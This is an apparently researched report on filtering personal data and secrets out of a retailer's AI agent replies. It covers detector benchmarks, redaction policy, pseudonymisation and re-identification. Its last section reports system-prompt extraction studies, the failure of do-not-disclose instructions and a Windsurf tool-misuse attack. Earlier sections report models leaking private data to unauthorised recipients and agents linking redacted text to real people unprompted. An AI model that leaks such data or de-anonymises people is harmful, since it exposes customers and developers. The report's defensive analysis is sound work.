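Having the model return the whole text is risky, because it can change parts that should stay the same. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "Thank you for your interest" came back with a placeholder for a name at the end, although the original contained no name. In *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, one of the models that Acharya and Shrestha (2025) trained for this job got stuck in loops and wrote 42% more text than it should have. In the retailer's case, a filter like this could alter a delivery date while removing a phone number.

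If a model only lists the sensitive strings, the rest of the text stays intact. Uppala tested GPT-4o on this task, and it did better than OpenAI's specialised detector on medical questions (F1 of 0.702 against 0.464) but worse on customer-support messages (0.420 against 0.596). GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

Language models are most useful for personal data that has no fixed form. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found only 2% of partially mentioned items.

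Language models can raise many false alarms when they search for personal data. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of links that companies send by text message, researchers used a language model to search 87,080 web pages for personal data and checked its alarms by hand. Only 553 of 1,916 were correct. In the raw data behind the pages, 148 of 1,958 were correct, a precision of under 8%. Most of the false alarms in the raw data were public information, such as company contact details, which the prompt had told the model to ignore.

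Training matters more than model size for detecting personal data. Garza and colleagues compared several language models with a much smaller entity model on the AI4Privacy texts. The small model had a precision of 0.907 and a recall of 0.982, compared with 0.886 and 0.900 for GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt. The best language model, which was trained specifically for the task, reached 0.973 and 0.981.

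These scores come from invented texts, and live conversation is harder. Acharya and Shrestha put their two best models into a chat program on Discord. The larger model's accuracy fell from 0.985 in testing to 0.876 on live messages, and it took 15.6 seconds per message. The smaller model took 1.46 seconds, but its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.788.

### How Privacy Filter labels a sentence

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that operators can run on their own computers. OpenAI built it from a small language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that assigns labels, so it can't rewrite a reply or invent text.

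The model detects eight categories of data: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and API keys. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then processes all the tokens in a single pass, using the text on both sides of each one, and scores each token against 33 labels.

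Of the 33 labels, 32 combine one of eight categories with one of four positions. A token can begin a span (B), continue it (I), end it (E) or form a whole span by itself (S). The last label, O, marks ordinary text. A similar model from Perplexity, *pplx-pii-masking*, has nine categories and so 37 labels.

Suppose each word in the sentence "Call Maya Chen today" is one token. The scores below are invented, and the table leaves out the other seven categories.

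| Label | Call | Maya | Chen | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O (ordinary text) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| B (begins a name) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| I (continues a name) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (ends a name) | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| S (whole name) | 0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Choosing the highest score in each column gives O, S, E, O. That sequence is impossible, because "Chen" would end a name that no earlier token began. Privacy Filter instead uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which finds the sequence with the highest total among those that obey the rules. B and I must lead to I or E in the same category, and the other labels must lead to O, B or S. The leading candidates are:

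- O, B, E, O: 4.0 + 2.0 + 2.4 + 4.0 = 12.4
- O, S, O, O: 4.0 + 2.3 + 1.6 + 4.0 = 11.9
- O, S, S, O: 4.0 + 2.3 + 0.9 + 4.0 = 11.2
- O, O, O, O: 4.0 + 1.0 + 1.6 + 4.0 = 10.6

The filter chooses the first sequence and masks "Maya Chen" as one name. With 33 labels, even four tokens have more than a million possible label sequences, but the program doesn't need to list them all. It works from left to right, and at each token it keeps only the best sequence ending in each label.

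Operators can trade precision against recall at this stage. Six settings each add a bonus or penalty whenever a sequence makes a certain kind of step, such as moving from one ordinary token to the next. According to *Interface*, a page of Software Mansion's developer documentation for the model, all six are zero by default, and raising the one for staying in ordinary text reduces false positives. Suppose the retailer sets it to 1. The sequence O, O, O, O makes three such steps, so its total rises to 13.6, the highest of any sequence, and the filter leaves the name unmasked. A negative value makes the filter mask more.

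### What Privacy Filter catches and misses

The first four rows below come from de Bourcy and colleagues, who counted individual tokens. The last two come from Uppala, who counted only exact spans, so those scores would be lower even if the model did equally well.

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k (invented texts in six languages) | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Credentials in program code | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 |
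| Legal and medical questions | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| Legal and medical questions, after training on 10% of the data | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Customer-support messages in English | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 |
| Financial documents in English | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 |

De Bourcy and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.974 on PII-Masking-300k after correcting its labels. They used GPT-5.4 to review spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset hadn't, and excluded about 10,000 that it classified as missing labels. This could only raise the score, so 0.960 is the safer figure.

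In program code, the filter caught nearly all the credentials, but a quarter of the tokens it flagged weren't part of a credential. It also often got the boundaries wrong, with an F1 of only 0.617 for exact spans. The filter would remove some harmless characters from the examples of an agent that helps customers with code.

Privacy Filter's precision on legal and medical questions is low partly because the dataset, SPY, counts only information about the person asking the question. Masking the name of that person's doctor or landlord therefore counts as an error. Training the model on 1% of the data raised F1 to 0.879, and training it on 10% raised F1 to 0.962. An operator whose rules differ from OpenAI's should expect poor results until it trains the model on its own examples, because a prompt can't change the model's rules.

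Uppala's customer-support test is the closest to the retailer's situation. More than half of the spans that Privacy Filter marked in that test were wrong. The model did best on the types that a regex can find easily, with an F1 of 0.975 for email addresses and 0.920 for phone numbers, compared with 0.394 for names and 0.304 for postal addresses.

Training on a few hundred labelled examples may help more than using a better general detector. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, on parts of these datasets. It overtook Privacy Filter, which had no such training, after about 500 examples of invented English text, and after 100 examples of customer-support messages in French, German or Spanish. On medical questions it needed about 1,000 examples, and then led by only 0.473 to 0.464. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted overlapping spans from it but required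 exact ones from Privacy Filter.

### Missing clues, other languages and odd formats

Many of the misses happen when a value appears without an explanation. In one test, de Bourcy and colleagues wrote short English texts such as "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571". Overall recall was 0.863 when the explanation came before the number, as it does here, 0.705 when it came after and 0.584 when there was none.

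| Category | Recall with clue first | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.318 |
| Private date | 0.894 | 0.220 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.214 |

A detector can recognise an email address by itself, but it needs a clue in the surrounding text to tell a phone number from other digits or a date of birth from other dates. If it flagged every number and date, it would also flag order numbers and delivery dates. A clue helps less when it comes afterwards, even though the model uses text on both sides, possibly because the model's initial training ran only from left to right.

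For tool arguments, the retailer can supply the missing clue by submitting "customer phone: 442 222 47571" to the detector instead of the number alone. When a text defined a code word as standing for an account number and gave the number later, recall fell as the gap between them grew.

De Bourcy and colleagues repeated the clue-first test in eleven other languages. Recall ranged from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean, compared with 0.956 in English. The model card gives both 0.956 and 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On a broader set of invented texts, recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

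Uppala found a far steeper drop. Privacy Filter's F1 on names in news and encyclopedia text was 0.397 in English, 0.038 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Encyclopedias mostly name public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone, so low scores there don't necessarily mean it would miss a customer's name. But that is also true of the English text, so it can't explain why the Ukrainian score was so much lower. A retailer with Ukrainian customers should test the model on Ukrainian replies before relying on it.

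Unusual formatting also causes errors. Recall was 0.631 when extra spaces broke up a value and 0.674 when the text spelled out digits as words. Line breaks mostly hurt precision, which fell to 0.453. In one case the model labelled two pieces of a split web address as people's names. These errors can occur without an attacker, since email programs often break long lines automatically.

### Innocent strings that set detectors off

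In a business email used as an example in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, the model masks names and contact details, but also a product's launch date and a project file number. The model's own definitions count a date as private if it identifies a private person, which a launch date doesn't. Dates seem to be a particular weakness. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested the model on the sample texts that come with it, and dates made up 44.5% of the false positives.

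| Innocent text | What a detector took it for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A product's launch date | A private date | OpenAI |
| Project file 4829-1037-5581 | An account number | OpenAI |
| Hashes, placeholders and sample keys | Credentials | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| "Pallet jack" | A person | Yashwant and colleagues |
| "Quantum Bistro" | A sensitive organisation name | Garza and colleagues |
| A company's public contact details | Personal data | *The Tragedy of Convenience* |

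The retailer's replies contain a lot of text that resembles personal data or credentials, such as product codes, delivery dates, brand names that are also surnames, and its own helpline number.

Some detectors may have learned these mistakes from their training data. Hsu and Berlin found that AI4Privacy labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. A detector trained on such examples will tend to treat any code of that shape, even a product code, as a passport number, and a benchmark with the same labels will count that as correct.

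To correct this, Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed definitions of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini use them to relabel 77 public datasets. In five categories, including passport and card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the items appeared only in AI4Privacy's original labels. Some of the new labels are debatable. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the new labels 68% and 72% of the time.

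Changing the labels can greatly change a detector's score. Hsu and Berlin trained a small detector on the new labels. It found 92% of the social security numbers in AI4Privacy when scored against those labels, but only 24% when the same output was scored against the original ones.

They also tested for false alarms on ordinary text, which most of the studies above didn't. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and adjusted it until it wrongly flagged any given category in at most 0.1% of them. At that setting, their detector found 97.6% of AI4Privacy's card numbers by the new labels, while two GLiNER models found 68.5% and 56.8%. It found fewer of AI4Privacy's phone numbers than Privacy Filter did (90.4% against 94.8%), but more of those in another dataset, Nemotron-PII (99.5% against 86.6%). It was also faster, taking a median of 20 milliseconds per text on a graphics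 processor, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter.

The comparison somewhat favours their detector, because the labels that decided what counted as a false alarm followed the same definitions as its training data. The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, so with all 12 switched on, up to 1.2% of conversations could contain a false alarm. The retailer's replies contain far more order and tracking numbers than ordinary chats, so the retailer would need to recalibrate the thresholds on its own clean replies.

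## Deciding what to redact and what to put in its place

A customer asks which address her tablet is being shipped to, and the agent looks up the order and replies with her street, house number and postcode. A good detector marks all three, so a filter that masks whatever the detector marks will delete the answer to her question. Improving the detector wouldn't fix this, because it was right to mark the address.

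### Contextual integrity

Researchers usually approach redaction through a theory called contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy means following a setting's norms about which information is appropriate there and who may pass it on. In an example from Zimmer (2005), *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a doctor seeking help with a diagnosis may tell colleagues a patient's symptoms and family history, but not the patient's name.

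The theory describes each flow of information by its subject, sender and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. In the flows below, the sender is always the retailer's agent and the information is always a delivery address.

| Whose address | Who receives it | Why | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's | The customer | She wants to check it | Allow |
| The customer's | The delivery company | To deliver the parcel | Allow |
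| The customer's | A company that analyses complaints | To count late deliveries | Remove |
| Another customer's | The customer | The agent fetched the wrong record | Remove |

The first three rows could contain exactly the same characters. A detector reports only the type of information, so it can't tell these cases apart.

*Say Something Else* (2026), a study of agents that write on a user's behalf, notes that a detail can be fine to tell a close friend, risky to tell a manager and unnecessary in a conversation about housing. It concludes that fixed filtering rules alone can't handle privacy. That conclusion is convincing for a personal assistant that writes to anyone about anything. But a retailer's agent has few recipients and few purposes, so the retailer can write most of the agent's rules in advance.

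### What the filter needs to know

Such rules depend on who is in the conversation, whose data the filter has found and where the text is going. The retailer's own systems supply the first two. The redactors that Yashwant and colleagues tested removed the known applicant's name wherever it appeared. For replies, the retailer can reverse this rule, so that the filter compares each marked span with the customer's record and masks only the spans that don't match. For text going to the complaints company, it masks every marked span.

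If the customer sent the tablet to a friend as a gift, the address in the reply is the friend's, but the customer typed it in herself, so the filter should compare spans with her orders as well as her profile. It also has to treat "14 Elm St" and "14 Elm Street" as the same address.

The rule also depends on the agent identifying the right person. Under the *τ-bench* policy, a name and zip code are enough, and a neighbour would know both. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate ordinary applications, notes that privacy norms also cover the form in which someone may receive information. When identification is weak, the agent could confirm the street name and leave out the house number.

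Some data seems harmless because it means nothing by itself. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and so escape norms about types of information. Similarly, a tracking number looks like a string of digits, but anyone who enters it on a courier's website may learn where the parcel is going.

The retailer could instead ask a language model to judge each disclosure. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with recipients who had no right to it. Checking disclosures against account records is more dependable where those records exist, and a model is better kept for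 free text that no record covers.

### How far people agree

*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of redaction based on contextual integrity. Its 200 documents span 11 categories, including order receipts, shipping labels, tax forms and server logs, and about half come from real sources. A filter should remove items labelled mandatory, such as API keys, in any setting. Other items are labelled contextual because the right decision depends on facts outside the document. The remaining text is safe to keep.

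Eighty-five people then redacted parts of the documents without seeing the labels. They removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and kept 94.1% of the safe text. The labels leave open whether to redact contextual items, so the 47.7% of these that participants removed isn't an error rate.

The figure near 50% seems to come from participants following different policies rather than from everybody guessing. Some removed nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. Two people who saw the same contextual item disagreed about 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items and 10% for safe text. If a retailer asks its staff to label examples without first agreeing on a policy, the labels will probably reflect a mixture of several policies, and a detector trained on them will learn that mixture.

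Existing redactions also influenced people slightly. Some participants started from a page that already had redactions, and the more closely these matched the labels, the more closely the finished page tended to match them. The correlation was weak (0.158), but it suggests that an employee reviewing a filter's output won't be a fully independent check on it.

### Scoring one line

Brynjólfsson and colleagues score a redacted document with a measure they call R-Score:

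$$\text{R-Score}=\frac{\text{total coverage of mandatory items}}{\text{number of mandatory items}+\text{contextual penalties}+\text{false positive penalties}}$$

Coverage is the share of an item's characters that the filter masks, so a fully masked item adds 1 to the numerator whatever its length. There is no penalty for a contextual item if the filter masks all or none of it. If the filter masks only part, the share still visible is added to the denominator. Masking safe text adds 1 to the denominator, or 2 if the filter masks an entire stretch of three or more characters between items.

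One of their worked examples is a line about a car:

`Vehicle: "5N1AT2MK4FC824170" "2015 Nissan Rogue" plate=321ABC`

The filter must redact the vehicle identification number and the number plate, but whether it redacts the description of the car depends on the context. The scores below are calculated using the formula.

| What the filter masks | Calculation | R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle number and plate | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.00 |
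| Vehicle number, plate and description | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle number and half of the plate | 1.5 ÷ 2 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle number only | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle number, plate and all the text between description and plate | 2 ÷ (2 + 2) | 0.50 |
| The whole line | 2 ÷ (2 + 5) | 0.29 |

In the last row, the penalty of 5 consists of 2 for "Vehicle:", 1 for the space between the quoted items and 2 for "plate=". Blacking out everything therefore scores worse than missing the plate. With a credential, most operators would rather black out everything than miss it, so they should also check recall on mandatory items.

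The top two rows have the same score because R-Score doesn't measure whether the description should stay. This is fair to filters with different policies, but a high score can't show that a filter follows the operator's own policy. The benchmark also presents each document without a user's question or a conversation, so it can't test the case of the customer's address, where the right decision depends on who asked.

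### Scores on RedactionBench

Brynjólfsson and colleagues evaluated 35 models, two of which turned out to be identical. They gave the large general-purpose models a file-editing tool, which worked better than asking for redactions in free text. The right-hand column covers a subset of 48 documents from the human study. That study left out code, data files, logs and terminal sessions because these usually need expert readers.

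| System | All 200 documents | 48-document subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Participants, by majority vote | not tested | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Best GLiNER model | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The models' lead over people is small, and both models in the table have successors. The human score uses the most common decision for each character, so it measures a group's performance rather than a typical person's.

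Scores varied more between kinds of document. GPT-5.4 scored 0.91 and Privacy Filter 0.64 on a category that includes shipping labels and proofs of delivery. On logs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.44 and Privacy Filter 0.23. A retailer that tests a filter on its replies and then uses it to clean its logs can expect much worse results on the logs.

### Four replacements for one text

After deciding to remove a name, the filter has to put something in its place. Suppose the agent sends the compensation agent this note about the missing tablet: "Maya Chen says the courier left her tablet with Rosa Diaz. Rosa Diaz says she gave it to Maya Chen's son."

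| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Black bars | ████ says the courier left her tablet with ████. ████ says she gave it to ████'s son. |
| Typed placeholders | [NAME] says the courier left her tablet with [NAME]. [NAME] says she gave it to [NAME]'s son. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | Laura Hill says the courier left her tablet with Joan Reed. Joan Reed says she gave it to Laura Hill's son. |
| Reversible tokens | [NAME_1] says the courier left her tablet with [NAME_2]. [NAME_2] says she gave it to [NAME_1]'s son. |

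With black bars or typed placeholders, the compensation agent can't tell whose son has the tablet, though typed placeholders do show that the missing words are names. The other two methods let the agent tell the people apart. Reversible tokens also come with a table that links each token to the original name, so a program can restore the names after the model answers. The retailer has to protect that table as carefully as the names.

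Placeholders are harder to keep consistent when people use short forms of a name. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, a full name became [PERSON_1] and the first name alone became [PERSON_2], although both referred to the same man. Pseudonyms can also fail by giving two people the same false name. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which tests reversible pseudonyms, found that an earlier system called Preempt reused 875 replacements across different names and restored only 72.9% of names correctly.

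The best replacement also depends on who will read the text. A customer can understand "[NAME]" or a black bar, but a realistic pseudonym would give her false information. If the filter replaced the name of the person who signed for her parcel with "Joan Reed", she might go looking for Joan Reed. Pseudonyms work better in text that only another model reads, and the program should restore the real names before any text reaches a person.

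A program should also make the replacements, because a model may reveal what it has removed. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) studies cases in which a model removes something from a document and then describes the removal in the version it delivers. From a note such as "removed the customer's medical details", the reader learns that the original contained medical details.

### What redaction does to later tasks

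Redaction barely harms some tasks and ruins others. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three language models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case, then tested them on redacted case documents, which had an average of 86 private items each. The scores are F1 averaged over the two outcomes, and most of the differences are within the variation between runs.

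| Redaction | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Typed placeholders | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random strings | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The same mask for everything | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The result presumably depends on what happened to the applicant and very little on their name. The same would be true if the retailer wanted to sort complaints into "late", "broken" and "wrong item". Redaction does more harm to other uses. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, "a 54-year-old female" becomes "a [DATE] female", and losing the patient's age would be serious in a clinical note.

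*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares several anonymization methods on harder tasks. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over long texts, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text and 0.70 with numbered placeholders. The score fell to 0.58 when all items in a category shared one label, and to 0.52 when all items shared one mask. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because the researchers restored the original names in the answers before marking them. This is impossible when several names share one mask, so a model could reason correctly and still lose the point.

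Numbered placeholders didn't help on RGB, a test in which models answer questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models lost between 22 and 44 points. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference on the three tests where the researchers tried it. All five models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but no model can recover a fact that is missing from the text.

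Two of their examples show what goes wrong. A question about solar eclipses became unanswerable when the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations, although neither is personal data. In the other example, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, and the tool replaced both prices with numbered placeholders. The placeholders showed that the prices differed but not which was higher, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

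Dates cause the same problem for the retailer. If a filter replaces the promised and actual delivery dates with [DATE_1] and [DATE_2], the compensation agent can't work out how late the parcel was. A program could calculate the delay first and send "six days late" instead. The delay is the only fact the agent needs, and it reveals less about the customer than the two dates would.

### Putting the real values back

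Reversible tokens keep personal data out of the text sent to the outside model, and the customer still gets a complete answer. They can also prevent the failed lookups that masked tool arguments cause, if the program restores the values before a call to the retailer's own systems runs.

The method only works if the detector finds every sensitive value, which is difficult in long documents. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested existing tools on 1,000 invented UK documents with about 26 sensitive values each. The best tool, GLiNER Guard Omni, hid 95.4% of the identifiers and 88.9% of the names, addresses and organisations, but left at least one complete value visible in 58.3% of the documents. The figure was 38.3% even for documents without typos or unusual number formats.

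Beskorovainyi then combined two of these tools with extra rules, which reduced the figure to 0.2%. The test documents came from the same generator used during development, so the result on real documents would probably be worse.

In a test of restoration, two small language models wrote summaries and reply letters from the masked documents. In English, the system restored all but one token across 760 answers. In Russian, it restored only about 94.6% of name tokens correctly, and roughly a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. Russian surnames change their endings depending on grammar, and the system often chose the wrong form, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov".

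Models also alter tokens, for example by dropping a bracket. Beskorovainyi's system accepts such variants, but a stricter program from another toolkit lost almost every altered token.

A model can also write tokens that the system never issued. One of the two models wrote 106 of them, and the other wrote none. Most of the saved examples referred to a second organisation, [ORG_2], in replies to documents that named only one. No program can restore these tokens, so the customer might receive a letter that tells her to contact [ORG_2]. A simple pattern search of the finished reply can catch them by looking for anything in the format of a token.

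Realistic pseudonyms are harder to check. If the model shortens "Laura Hill" to "Ms Hill" and the program doesn't recognise it, the false name stays in the reply and looks normal. In *Veil-Then-Reveal*, the program restored every pseudonym that a model repeated, but models often didn't repeat them. The share of protected values that came back ranged from 42.2% with a Llama model to 79.7% with a Phi model. The missing values aren't necessarily errors, since a good answer may not need to mention every name in the question.

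### Identifying people from redacted text

Removing a name protects a person only if the rest of the text doesn't identify them. *SurrogateShield* (2026), another system that uses realistic pseudonyms, tested whether a Claude model could recover the original values from altered messages, and the model recovered none in 100 attempts. This shows that the pseudonyms didn't reveal the original values, but it doesn't rule out someone working out who a message was about from the rest of its text.

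Wen and Li (2026) tested this second question in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interview transcripts from public information about real people, removed direct identifiers and asked language models to identify each person. The best models succeeded on about 48% of the transcripts, most of them with the help of web search. Wen and Li then took 143 transcripts in which at least one of 12 model configurations had identified the person, and edited them in several ways.

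| Edit | Characters changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing spans that a specially trained model marked | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio had masked the named entities, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. Kimi K3 alone reached the same figure, so the combined figure may be too low. Presidio detects categories such as names and places, but ordinary phrases can identify someone too. A job, a project and a period of time may together fit only one person, even if each fits thousands. Wen and Li cite an older estimate that zip code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

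These rates don't apply to a retailer's customers. Everyone in the dataset had posted about themselves online and linked to pages about their work, and most people have less information about themselves online. The 143 transcripts were also ones that models could already identify. But Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes link redacted text to a real person without being asked.

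Stronger editing can make a text less useful because, as Li and Li (2026) point out in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, the details that identify a person are often the ones that make the text worth analysing. False details reduced identification the most in Wen and Li's test, but they also make the text untrue. Some models noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. Wrong guesses can also do harm by linking the text to an unrelated person.

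For the retailer, the risk is greatest in free text that goes to outside companies. A complaint might come from "the only vet on the island, whose tablet broke the week she opened her new surgery". That description contains no name, address or number, so a detector would pass it unchanged. If the outside company only counts broken tablets, the retailer can send it just the product code and the word "broken".

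A similar gap exists in replies. When Wen and Li told the models to protect privacy, the average success rate fell to 21.6%. But in 58% of the answers that withheld the name, the model still described the person in detail, for example by giving their occupation, employer and field of research. An output filter that looks only for names would let those descriptions through.

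## What a leaked system prompt exposes and whether to hide it

The retailer's filter may also have to guard the agent's system prompt, which contains its service policy, style guidance and internal limit on refunds. Whether a filter for the prompt is worth building depends on how often prompts leak and what a stranger could do with a leaked one.

### How often prompts leak

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) reports attempts to extract the system prompts of 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sample from each platform covered a range of popularity levels, functions and categories. An application on the GPT Store or Poe is mostly a system prompt written for an existing model,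 while the other four platforms also support tools and workflows.

The researchers collected extraction requests that security communities had published and sent each one to each application ten times. If a developer had given contact details, they confirmed a leak by asking the developer whether the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they confirmed a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers who read the logs separately both accepted it.

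By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. The rates ran from 81.0% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. (Yang and colleagues don't say which platform is which.)

About 52% of the leaking applications had prompts that included an instruction not to disclose them. The exact failure rate of such instructions is unknown because nobody saw the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, but it was at least about 80%. If all 136 had the instruction, about 553 of the 689 applications with it leaked, and if fewer had it, the failure rate was higher. *Just Ask* (2026), a study in which coding agents extract prompts from other models, also found that telling a model not to reveal its prompt gave minimal protection.

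### What the confirmation could miss or overcount

A model can return the same text every time it is asked for its system prompt, and the text can still be wrong. A holiday-planning application might make up plausible instructions for planning holidays, and do so ten times out of ten. A decoy prompt, which some developers plant as a defence, would also come back consistently.

Asking the developers would settle whether the extracted text is real. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 of them but don't report how many confirmed it. Some leaks were certainly real, since developers responded by revoking credentials or deleting personal data from their prompts. *Just Ask* also somewhat supports the repetition test. In its validation, two versions of a prompt differed in wording but contained the same working instructions.

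The method could also miss leaks because it does not count an application that reveals its prompt in three attempts out of ten, although an attacker needs only one successful attempt. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that 98.8% of 10,000 applications on the GPT Store disclosed their instructions in response to carefully written requests. The later study included the GPT Store among its six platforms, and none exceeded 93.5%. Differences in the requests and in the rules for counting a leak could explain the gap.

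Planting a secret in the system prompt removes most of the doubt about whether a leak is real, because researchers can check the output for a string they chose. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) used this method on models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Of 363 catalogue entries, 296 leaked the secret, 50 hadn't leaked it by the end of the test, and the researchers discarded 17. The researchers caution that this isn't a rate for models in general, and that a model that leaks a planted string might still protect text that looks sensitive. They also don't treat the 50 that didn't leak it as secure.

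The exact rate for a retailer's agent is therefore unknown, but the retailer should expect a persistent user to get the prompt. Prompts can also leak without involving the model. Open WebUI is a program that companies use to run their own chat pages. According to OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), a security advisory, the page requested a list of available models when an ordinary user logged in, and the response included the models' system prompts. A filter on the model's replies could not have caught this leak.

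### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by type. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Content | Share of leaked prompts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic: what the application does and the rules it follows | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how it calls tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Content from a knowledge base, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
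| Developers' personal data, such as home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private service addresses | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

The most harmful contents are rare. In one popular travel-planning application, the developer put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the prompt so the agent could plan routes. Anybody who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported the leak.

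These shares may be higher for a company's own agent. Many of the 1,200 applications were little more than a prompt, but the retailer's agent has several tools and internal rules, so its developers have more that they could mistakenly put in the system prompt.

### The case for secrecy

The prompt may be most of the product for someone selling an application on one of these stores. A competitor who has the task logic can build a copy without writing and testing that logic themselves. Hiding the text only partly prevents this, because other researchers have built working imitations of prompts by studying an application's inputs and outputs. It's also unclear how much a leaked prompt helps a copier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores in LeakBench, their test of defences, don't measure how useful the leaked text would be.

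Secrecy is easier to justify for defence rules. A user who knows exactly which requests a model should refuse can look for wording that the rules don't cover. Nearly all the leaked defence rules came from one platform and were meant to protect its underlying model, so one application that leaks them could weaken the defences of others that use the same model.

A leaked prompt can also help with a later attack. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, where an attacker could use leaked prompt logic to misuse a tool for reading web pages and extract configuration files that may hold credentials. The tool had too little protection, and restricting it would have stopped the attack even with the prompt leaked. Hiding the prompt might have delayed the attack.

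Alibaba and Baidu classed system prompt leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while the other four platforms acknowledged the reports without giving a severity rating.

### The case against relying on secrecy

In its 2025 guidance on system prompt leakage, OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a password, the mistake was storing the password there. Revealing which users have special permissions is dangerous mainly when the application relies on the model to enforce those permissions. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by using the application and watching what it refuses.

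OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. This is a risk if the chatbot itself enforces the limit, but if the bank's payment system does, the attacker has learned only a number that most customers could discover by trying.

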